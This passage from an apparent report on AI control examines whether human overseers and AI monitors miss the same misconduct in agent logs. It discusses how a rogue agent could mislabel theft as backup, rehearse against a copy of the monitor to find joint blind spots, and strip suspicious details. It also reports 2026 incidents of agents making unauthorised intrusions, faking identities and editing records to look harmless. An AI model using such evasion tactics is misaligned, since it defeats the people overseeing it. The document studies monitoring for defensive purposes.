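Their attempt to make a model's errors less like people's by changing its instructions is more useful for the company. Asking for contrarian reasoning lowered the correlation from 0.96 to 0.50 on ForecastBench and from 0.22 to −0.34 on the experiments, where the model's own forecasts also became less accurate. Other instructions had little effect, and asking the model to correct for human errors raised the correlation on ForecastBench to 0.995. The company could tell its monitor to look for whatever a person would overlook, but it would have to test whether this reduced the number of problems that both the monitor and people miss or only made the monitor worse.

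*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compares the wrong answers chosen by models and students on 3,202 four-option exam questions, each answered by at least 50 students. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer about half the time, and up to 59% of the time for some of the larger models. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%.

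Half may be close to the rate expected from another student. In an example Liu and colleagues use to explain their method, the three wrong options attract 30%, 20% and 15% of students, so 46% of those who err pick the most common one. The models were openly available, with up to 72 billion parameters, and they often erred because they didn't know the material. The smallest got more than half of the questions wrong.

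Although the result doesn't show whether models and students fail on the same questions, it weakens the case for asking both the overseer and the monitor to explain what an upload was. Asking both helps only if their wrong explanations differ. If an agent calls its upload a backup, "backup" is probably the most tempting wrong explanation for both of them, and they will often both give it.

### What happens when people see the model's answer

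All the human figures so far come from people who judged alone. Shi and colleagues also tested two ways of helping raters. In the first, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and with no sign of which one Sonnet preferred. In the second, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

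| | Unaided | With Sonnet's suggestions | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Right where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Right where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, rising slightly with Gemini's help. But assisted raters became more accurate where the model was right and less accurate where it was wrong, so they corrected far fewer of its errors. By the formula for φ, the error correlation over all items rises from about 0.4 to 0.62 with Sonnet's suggestions and 0.68 with Gemini's subtasks. An assisted person's errors were thus at least as correlated with those of the model that helped them as the two models' errors were with each other. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, people missed more dangers when assisted, and their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions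 and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks.

For example, in one conversation an AI assistant answered a question about eating disorders in a way that presumed the user was male. When the user asked about this, it replied that it had no information about their gender. All three unaided raters recognised the reply as deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included the right answer, but Sonnet gave more weight to the reply being truthful, and two of the three assisted raters accepted this. On Liars' Bench, when the answer Sonnet gave the most weight was wrong and another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who picked from the list chose the right one. They could not see which answer had the most weight, so Sonnet's written reasons for it were presumably more convincing.

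Gemini's subtasks left raters little to do except review its work. On CulturalBench, it filled in 96% of the answers and left no blanks in 86.5% of sessions.

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected the three sets of judgements in separate studies, with no record of random assignment, so the assisted raters may have differed from the unaided ones to begin with. On two datasets, the assistants also lacked the web search that the comparison models had. Worse advice could explain some of the lost accuracy there, including a 26-point drop on factual questions with Sonnet's suggestions.

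A randomised trial makes it more likely that seeing the model's answer was itself a cause. Amoei and colleagues report that when Qazi and others (2026) gave physicians incorrect recommendations from a language model, the physicians' accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. In Shi and colleagues' study, accuracy fell by a similar amount, 14 to 16 points, where the model was wrong.

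Xu and colleagues found a milder effect when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second change could be chance. So the suggestions did not make people worse at correcting the model's errors. But the test used only items on which the model had low confidence. On such items, the model's second answer may have been right more often, and its reasons for the first may have been less persuasive. A monitor that is confidently wrong about a log is more dangerous, and the other two studies are closer to that case.

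The person can also influence the model. In another randomised trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, Everett and others (2026) had a model diagnose cases either before or after a clinician. In a sample of 58 cases, the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's. The company would also have to keep the overseer's verdict out of the monitor's prompt.

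Showing an overseer the evidence a model has found may be safer than showing its verdict. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Rishub Jain and others, in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its evidence but not its conclusion. For a question of fact, that evidence could be a page of search results. Evidence is harder to separate from a verdict when a monitor reviews a log of 400 lines, because highlighting one line more or less gives the verdict, and highlighting nothing may persuade the overseer that there is nothing to find.

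## Cases unlike those seen before

A company can test its overseer and its monitor on every kind of theft it knows about, but a rogue agent may do something else. Whether a person or a model is the better judge of a new case depends on what is new about it.

Sometimes only the wording is new. The agent copies the password file to an outside server as before, but it uses a program with an unfamiliar name, and the transfer is labeled "telemetry" instead of "backup". In other cases the structure is new, so a familiar sign leads to the wrong verdict. The log shows an ordinary backup to the usual provider, but the company ended its contract with that provider last week. Finally, the wrongdoing may be of a kind nobody has listed. The agent might add polite notes to customer records, and other agents will later read those notes as instructions. It has permission to make all of these edits, and no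 file leaves the company.

### New wording

The same changes of wording often lead both people and models into error. In one pair of stories from Studdiford and Lupyan, Ali pushes on a wagon. Both people and models usually answer correctly when the story says that the wagon moved and asks where Ali was, but they usually get it wrong when the story says that Ali is in the wagon and asks what happens next. In the invented settings that Richardson and colleagues used, too, a larger share of the stronger models' errors matched the fallacies predicted for people.

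If the agent only renames its upload program, the overseer and the monitor will probably miss some of the same cases. They won't miss all the same ones, because people and models matched only moderately on individual stories.

Models can also depend on familiar wording in a way that people may not. Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 100 multiple-choice questions from a standard medical test and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". An expert confirmed that this was the only correct choice in 68 of them, as The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports. The medical content was unchanged, but PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* reports that the models' accuracy dropped, sometimes by more than half. Doctors might also do worse on the altered questions, because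 ruling out every listed answer is harder than recognising the right one. Still, a company that asks its monitor to label each upload as "backup", "update" or "theft" should find out what the monitor does when none of the labels fits.

### When the familiar answer is wrong

People also stick to familiar answers. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out water using three jars. In one problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first once and the third twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several problems that could be solved this way, Luchins gave participants jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The same method still works, but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had practised the long method used it, while those who hadn't nearly always found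 the short one.

The long method produces the right amount there, so using it isn't a mistake. But Luchins also set a problem with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, where the long method gives 42 and only 28 − 3 works. Many of the practised participants couldn't solve it, though beginners find it easy. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

An overseer who has approved a hundred genuine backups is like one of the practised participants, and may approve the backup to the former provider without thinking. A new overseer might ask who the provider is. The monitor's tendencies come mostly from its training text, so the monitor and the overseer will miss the same log if the same pattern is common in that text and in the overseer's experience. A company could reduce this overlap by choosing an overseer whose experience differs from what the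 monitor was trained on.

Studdiford and Lupyan used their stories to compare people directly with a model on altered situations. When an action had its usual effect on an object, people chose the right outcome 92% of the time. When a small change prevented the effect, as in the story with the soup on the table, they were right 79% of the time. In stories about actions that move things, their accuracy fell from 88% to 70%. Gemma 4 12B's preference for the right answer was also much weaker in the altered stories, and in those about movement it slightly preferred the wrong answer on average. So the same kinds of alteration made the stories harder for both people and this small model, although the strongest models in the study got most of the stories right.

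*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to professional judgement. It presents mARC, a set of 100 medical questions in which familiar cues suggest a standard response but some detail makes that response wrong. One patient takes blood thinners and is lethargic, which would normally suggest bleeding in the brain, but this patient has an imaginary condition and was born without a brain. The right answer is to ask for more history, but GPT-4o chose to reverse the blood thinners because of a possible haemorrhage. Five physicians averaged 66% on the whole set. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model, scored 50%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%.

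That gap has since closed. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, tested newer models on the same questions, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%. The physicians scored 66%, but there were only five of them, so the model's lead could be chance.

Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. They asked Claude each question 15 times, varying the patient's age by a few days. Claude was right at least 11 times out of 15 on 11 of these questions, wrong at least 11 times on 5, and in between on the other 4. They take this as evidence that strong models can avoid the mistakes people make.

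The counts imply that Claude's accuracy was between 47% and 75% on the 20 questions most physicians missed, and between 75% and 82% on the other 80. The error correlation φ between Claude and the physicians' majority verdict was therefore between about 0 and 0.33. The majority verdict was right on 80% of all questions and would have corrected between 57% and 80% of Claude's errors. So on these altered questions, people and the model were probably useful checks on each other, and their errors may have been almost independent.

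This is good news for the company, but it comes from a small test. Physicians got 36% of the answers right on the 20 questions that most of them missed, so on at least 16 of those questions, three of the five physicians were wrong and two were right. With five different physicians, the majority might have been right on many of them. Some of the intended answers are also open to argument. Three other physicians had screened the questions, but they voted on whether a medical graduate could reasonably be expected to answer each one, not on whether the intended answer was correct. The company also has only one overseer, who would correct fewer errors than a majority of five.

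Newer models still show the effect to some extent. *MedEinst* (2026) describes a test in which altered details change the right diagnosis, and reports substantial errors among 15 models and two medical agents. It sorts the failures of reasoning models into three types: overlooking the decisive detail, stopping reasoning too early, and noticing the detail but reasoning back to the familiar diagnosis. The last type is the hardest to fix by asking for longer reasoning. In the same way, a monitor could notice that the backup contract has ended and conclude that somebody must have forgotten to update the settings.

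### Games without instructions

In mARC, the facts needed for the right answer are all familiar, even if their combination is odd. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games, the player has to work out even the rules and the goal. Each game shows a grid of coloured cells and offers a few keys or clicks. The games have several levels, which introduce new rules or combine earlier ones, and the designers avoided words, numbers and recognisable objects.

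The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, announced it in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve 100% of the games and that the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, but these two figures measure different things.

The human figure is the share of games that people solved, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The foundation had about ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished, so people solved every game that remained. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each of the 25 public games. All ten players finished one game, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Altogether, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The rate is probably lower for the other games, which are harder for both people and AI.

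On the other hand, a determined person might do better than 42%. Players had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each one they solved, on top of at least $115 for the session. Across all the games tested, half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, and a serious overseer might keep trying for longer.

The models' figure depends on efficiency as well as success. On each level that a model completes, its score is

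level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model used and h is the median number among the people who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the median person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The score has an upper limit, and later levels count for more. A forum critic, momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, called the comparison "basically p-hacking", since people who fail don't lower the human baseline. The accusation is too strong, because the foundation describes its method openly, and the models really could do very little in March. But the critic is right that 100% is not what an ordinary person would score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

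Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also scored below 1%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. The table combines figures from the launch paper and OpenAI with those in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
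| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it can see and remember. With the Standard harness, Astra kept only its own written notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning and summarised the history when it grew too long. Earlier, OpenAI had found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves from view, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Changing both settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

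The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, while the 99.9% is closer to what Astra can do when it keeps its train of thought, as a person does. If OpenAI's estimate that the average person scores 48% on the easier games is about right, even 62.7% on the harder private games is probably above average. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Similarly, if the company's monitor reads a long log in separate pieces and loses its reasoning between them, it may fail on a new case it could otherwise have understood.

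High scores are also limited to the most capable models. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81% and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.42%. All three scored at least 89% on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's first set of puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from a few examples. A company that wants a cheap monitor to read every log could therefore choose one that does well on familiar types of puzzles but very poorly on new types.

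### Whether the games defeat people and models alike

It is hard to tell from the overall scores whether people and models make the same errors, but there is a hint in the results from two of the public games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let Opus 4.6 run code to search its earlier moves. This raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87, which half of the people finished. Its score stayed at 0% on BP35, which only 2 of 14 people finished. Two games can't establish a pattern, but we would expect these results if some games are hard for every kind of player.

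Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the games and compared this with the published reasoning of models on the same games. Both often relied on comparisons with things they already knew, people in 26% of their successful runs and models in 22%. One person playing BP35 took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. A model compared another game to peg solitaire.

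People gave rough descriptions, such as "it follows me", in half of their runs, compared with 14% for the models, which more often tracked exact positions and timings. People were also more likely to explore without a hypothesis. That habit might help an overseer notice the odd notes in the customer records, since no hypothesis about theft would lead anyone to look there.

People corrected 11 of the 15 false beliefs the study identified in them about the rules (73%), and the models corrected a similar proportion, 451 of 593 (76%). The study covers only successful human runs, and the model figure also comes from successful runs, so the comparison can't show which false beliefs make people or models fail. The totals of 15 and 593 aren't comparable, because people don't say everything they think.

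### Whether people are the better judges of new cases

By September 2026, Astra had matched people at the games in ARC-AGI-3, a test that in March had seemed to support the view that people handle novelty better than models do. The test's launch paper argued that a model reasons well only where it has enough background knowledge and where its training could check answers exactly, while human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of the subject in this way. Scores also rose on the previous test in the series, from a best of 3.0% in May 2025, reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), to 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

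Part of this progress may come from practice. Developers can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train it on the correct solutions. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. It points out that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's own numbering of colours while solving one of the puzzles, although nobody had given it that numbering. There is no such evidence about Astra and the new games. But if developers did train models on similar games, the new games were more familiar to the models than to people, and a high score would be weaker evidence of how the models handle a case that nobody prepared them for.

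This kind of practice needs a clear signal of success, which a log doesn't provide. Someone playing ARC-AGI-3 knows there is a goal, can try an action and see what changes, and can tell when they have finished a level. But the overseer and the monitor can't rerun the agent's overnight work to see what would have happened if something had been different. They also don't know whether there is anything to find, and in most logs there isn't. The foundation says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent how open-ended the real world is.

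Recognising new wrongdoing also requires knowing what the company would object to. The notes in the customer records break no rule, but an employee who knows what the records are for might wonder why a customer's file contains a message that no customer or colleague needs. A monitor could flag the message for the same reason if somebody had told it what the records are for, but much of what employees know of this kind is unwritten.

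The case for people here rests on argument rather than measurement, and there is also an argument against it. Most people's ideas of wrongdoing come from familiar kinds such as theft, fraud and sabotage, and models learned their ideas largely from what people wrote about those kinds. A form of misconduct that only an AI agent would think of may be unfamiliar to both people and models. In that case, the overseer and the monitor would both read the log correctly and still clear it.

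Models may also come to handle unfamiliar cases better than people do. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. However, these were new examples of something people have sought for decades, and a model searching for flaws has a rough definition to work from. The result suggests that a monitor could find a new way of stealing passwords, but it is weaker evidence about whether the monitor would flag the notes.

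We can no longer safely assume that people handle new puzzles better than models do, and on the altered medical questions the best models do at least as well as physicians. The physicians were still useful because they made different errors, which is a better reason to keep a human overseer than a general belief in human judgement. For wrongdoing that nobody has listed in advance, nobody can yet say with confidence whether a human or a model reader would do better, or how often both would fail.

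The company can learn a little by asking a few employees to invent kinds of misconduct that appear in neither the overseer's instructions nor the monitor's. It could plant examples in realistic logs and count how many get past the overseer, the monitor and both. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the monitor, since the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 100% in eight months. The test would still cover only misconduct that people could imagine.

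## Rare cases and a culprit that hides

A test with planted thefts can make the overseer and the monitor look more reliable than they are in ordinary work, for two reasons. First, real thefts may be extremely rare, but the company has to plant them fairly often to avoid waiting years for a result. Second, a rogue agent might know what the overseer and the monitor tend to miss, while the employees who invent the planted thefts don't.

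### How rarity affects people

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in pictures of overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

Suppose the monitor misses 20% of guilty logs, the overseer's misses are unrelated to the monitor's, and reading logs works like searching these pictures. In a test where half of the logs are guilty, the monitor and overseer would both miss the same 1.4% of the guilty ones (7% of 20%). If only one log in a hundred is guilty, they would both miss 6% (30% of 20%). The share missed by both would more than quadruple because guilty logs are rarer, even though the two readers' errors are still unrelated.

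Real misconduct may be much rarer than one log in a hundred. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed old tests in which its models could have reached the internet. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, it found six runs with unauthorised access to outside organisations among 141,006. At that rate, an overseer who read 100 logs a day would see such a run about once in a working year. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

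Researchers have found the effect even in trained professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it particularly stubborn. Reading a 400-line log differs from searching a picture, so these miss rates are only a rough guide to how often an overseer would miss something.

Why people miss rare targets matters because it affects which logs the overseer misses. People respond faster when targets are rare, and *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to this haste, since people correct them when they can change their answer. Michael Van Wert and others later found that people still missed many rare targets in more realistic baggage images, even when they could correct themselves. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues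 (2026) studied 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to wandering attention. If haste and wandering attention fully explained the overseer's extra misses, those misses would be more or less random and would coincide with the monitor's only by chance.

But some misses depend on the target. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, participants searched the same displays twice. When a display involved a common and a rare kind of target, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of displays, compared with 6.8% expected by chance. The excess was greatest for the rare kind. An overseer may therefore repeatedly miss one unusual kind of theft, and the monitor may also be poor at detecting it.

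People also miss more signals the longer they watch for them. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment in which people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in such experiments is gone in a moment, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. A log also stays in view, so an overseer who notices that their attention has drifted can go back.

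Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and having people search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one increased the detection of rare targets. It interrupted normal work with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into a screener's work was no better than having two people screen each image. The company already has two readers, so planting thefts in the overseer's daily work may add little protection, though it would measure how many thefts the overseer misses.

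### Whether rarity affects a monitor

A monitor that reads each log in a fresh prompt has no memory of earlier logs, and its weights don't change as it works, so a thousand innocent logs in a row should not affect how it reads the next one. This is inferred from how the systems work, because no published experiment seems to have varied the share of guilty cases and counted a language model's misses.

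The company could still create a low-prevalence effect by accident. If it saves money by putting 50 logs in one prompt, the monitor may have written "acceptable" 49 times before it reaches a log that contains a theft. Because it was trained to predict likely text, it may then be more likely to write "acceptable" again. A single long log could have a similar effect if the theft comes after hundreds of routine lines. Staff could also make the monitor more lenient, because when almost every alarm is false, somebody will probably raise the threshold for sounding one.

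Models are also sensitive to how rarely something appears in their training text. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports that small language models correctly diagnosed between 0.7% and 4.6% of cases of ultra-rare diseases, while a retrieval system got about 24% right. The paper does not claim to separate the rarity of a disease from how little people have written about it. For the company, these are quite different. Phishing emails may be rare in its logs, but a monitor can learn from the many descriptions of them in its training text. Misconduct by AI agents may be rare in both the logs and the training text, in which case the overseer has had no practice at spotting it and the monitor has had little to learn from.

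### Believing what one is told

When the agent labels a transfer "backup", the label may be a lie. People tend to believe statements whether or not they are true, which is known as truth bias. In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying. People were right 54% of the time. They believed 61% of the true statements but recognised only 47% of the lies.

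In experiments like these, about half of the statements are usually lies. If only 100 statements in 10,000 were lies, a person with the same success rates would catch 47 of them and wrongly flag 3,861 true statements. Somebody who believed everything would be right 99% of the time. According to psychologist Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious, and this usually serves them well because most people are honest. But it works badly for an overseer, whose job is to catch the few lies.

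Language models have shown the same tendency. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested several models, including GPT-4o-mini and others with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on written statements. With simple prompts, the models judged statements truthful too often. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made small models call more statements deceptive, but in larger models the truth bias returned with every type of prompt, and accuracy hardly improved. The paper suggests that models tuned to be helpful may judge whether a statement is plausible without considering why someone would make it. A model that does this could accept a false label on a backup, because such a label is very plausible.

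Emilio Barkett and others reported in 2025 that reasoning models had less truth bias than other models but still more than people, based on 4,800 judgements by eight models. The bias may also depend on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more suspicious than people of the insider-trading reports used by Shi and colleagues.

Even if both readers have a truth bias, they may be lenient about different logs. They are more likely to both miss the same deceptive log if the agent removes whatever would make either of them suspicious. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compared how well people and a language model could rewrite statements to fool an automated lie detector. The model was better than people at making lies pass as truthful, succeeding 90.6% of the time. According to the paper, making a lie sound true only requires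 removing suspicious details. An agent that writes its own log can do this before either reader sees the log.

### What an average over many logs hides

The company might try to settle the matter with a very large test. Suppose it collects logs of 10,000 thefts, 9,900 of them familiar and 100 carefully hidden by an agent. The overseer and the monitor each miss 10% of the familiar thefts, and 4% of them get past both. Each also misses 50 of the hidden thefts. The table shows the results if their misses on the hidden thefts are unrelated, and if both miss the same 50.

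| | Unrelated misses | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden thefts that both readers miss | 25 | 50 |
| Hidden thefts that only the overseer catches | 25 | 0 |
| φ over the hidden thefts | 0 | 1 |
| φ over all 10,000 logs | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The overseer catches half of the hidden thefts that get past the monitor if its misses are unrelated to the monitor's, and none if their misses are identical. The pooled φ barely differs between the two situations because familiar thefts make up 99% of the logs. In a test of this size, the 95% margin of error on φ is about ±0.03, so the company couldn't reliably use it to tell them apart.

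The comparison of Anna and Ben showed why innocent logs should not count towards φ. Here every log is guilty, but averaging over all 10,000 still obscures what the company needs to know. It would learn far more from testing only the 100 hidden thefts, where φ is either 0 or 1, but it is hard to know which thefts belong in that smaller test.

### A culprit that chooses its method

A rogue agent can also choose how to steal. Suppose there are 100 ways to take the password file. The overseer misses 30 of them and the monitor misses 20, including 6 that both miss. We would expect the same overlap if the readers' errors were independent, so φ is 0. The readers' chance of catching the agent depends on what it knows about them.

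| What the agent knows | Methods it would choose from | Chance that a reader catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 94% |
| What the overseer misses | 30 | 80% |
| What the monitor misses | 20 | 70% |
| What both miss | 6 | 0% |

Lowering φ is less useful against a well-informed agent. If the company reduced the number of joint misses from six to three, an agent that chose at random would succeed half as often, but one that knew all three would still succeed every time. To stop the second agent, the company would have to remove every joint miss or make any that remain hard to find.

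An agent that tried methods at random would need about 14 attempts on average to find one of the six. This should protect the company, because it shuts the agent down the first time either reader objects. But if the agent can rehearse against a copy of the monitor, it can find the monitor's 20 misses without risk, and would then need only about three real attempts on average. Rehearsal is easiest when the agent and the monitor are the same model, or when anyone can download the monitor's model.

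The Go program that learned to beat KataGo practiced against fixed copies of it, but an agent has no copy of a human overseer to practice against. It can still learn from the overseer's past verdicts, if it has access to them, or guess the overseer's likely mistakes from the vast amount that people have written about human error. This gives the company another reason to avoid a monitor with human-like errors, because an agent could guess many of them the same way. Misses that come from an oddity of one tokenizer would be harder to guess, though practice might reveal them.

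Shutting down one agent also may not erase what it has learned. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), described below, an agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. If agents share their failures in this way, the 14 attempts could come from 14 different agents.

The 0% in the table assumes that each reader always responds to a given method the same way. If the overseer misses the agent's best method 60% of the time and the monitor independently misses it 90% of the time, the method gets past both only 54% of the time. The company can add uncertainty by choosing between two overseers at random each morning. If no method gets past all three readers, even an agent that knows all their weaknesses will be caught at least half the time, as long as it can't find out which overseer is on duty.

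### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

Several real incidents in 2026 give some idea of who notices first when AI agents do things nobody authorised. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from the AI model and dataset host Hugging Face, describes an intrusion by agents that turned out to be OpenAI's. OpenAI later published a technical report. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct a breach of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. AISI's *Incident Report* covers an agent that tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the breaches Anthropic found when it reviewed old tests.

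| Incident | Who or what noticed first |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | At Hugging Face, a system that uses language models to sort security signals |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI's review of past runs, by 12 August |
| Public software project, 25–28 July | The project's human maintainer, who refused the code; at AISI, a network alert |
| Three organisations, reported 30 July | Anthropic's review of past transcripts |
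| Outside chatbot, 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring system, after about 15 minutes |

OpenAI had earlier warnings of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. Under the company's rule, the alert alone would have stopped that run. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. That is easier to see in hindsight, and stopping work at every alert would also stop a lot of innocent work.

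The Medicare breach looks more like a joint miss, since neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed it at the time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But there is no record that a person and a monitor both read the agent's log and cleared it. If the breach went unnoticed because nobody looked, it isn't evidence about how often readers err together. Even after OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, staff didn't see the message until the next afternoon.

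The software maintainer is the best example of a person catching an agent trying to deceive people. The agent had created false identities to press for approval of its code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI credits human review with helping to prevent harm, but warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided. Nobody knows whether an AI monitor would have done as well, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

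Noticing a problem only helps if somebody interprets it correctly and acts. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that in the September case, a human reviewer started work three minutes after the monitoring system's alert, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI also found that it had misinterpreted some alerts. When an agent hadn't obtained the information it was looking for, OpenAI had taken this as a sign that the agent hadn't reached an outside service, although it had sent requests to one. Either a person or a model could make that inference.

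OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on some of the agents' runs from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging for monitors, but the runs were already known to contain misbehavior, so the test didn't measure false alarms. It also didn't show whether a person reading the same runs unaided would have caught what the system missed.

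### Why the known incidents prove little

Even if a person had caught the culprit in five out of five incidents, the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 55%. The incidents are also not fully independent. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 runs, but 17 came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, and most were part of one agent's sustained effort. The agents were mostly trying to complete their assigned tasks, in tests with some of the usual safeguards turned off. An agent that hides its own aim during ordinary work might be harder to notice.

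The known incidents are also only the ones that someone discovered and reported, so there may be others. OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that its agents had taken over a German wiki, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Transluce, an outside research lab, found an unsuccessful attack on a US Department of Education website by agents that probably came from OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*.

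One might hope to estimate the missing incidents from those that somebody caught. Ecologists do something similar when they tag some of the fish in a lake and see how many in a second catch have tags. Applied to guilty logs, the method gives

estimated total = (caught by overseer × caught by monitor) / caught by both

Suppose there are 100 guilty logs, of which the overseer catches 70 and the monitor 80. If their errors are independent, they catch 56 in common, and the estimated total is correctly 100. If they instead both miss 14 logs, φ is about 0.44, close to the 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured between people and models. They then catch 64 in common, and the estimated total falls to 87.5. Since at least one reader catches 86 logs, the company would conclude that both had missed only one or two, rather than 14.

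The more the readers' errors overlap, the more complete the company's list of caught culprits looks. Planted thefts avoid this problem because the company knows how many it planted.
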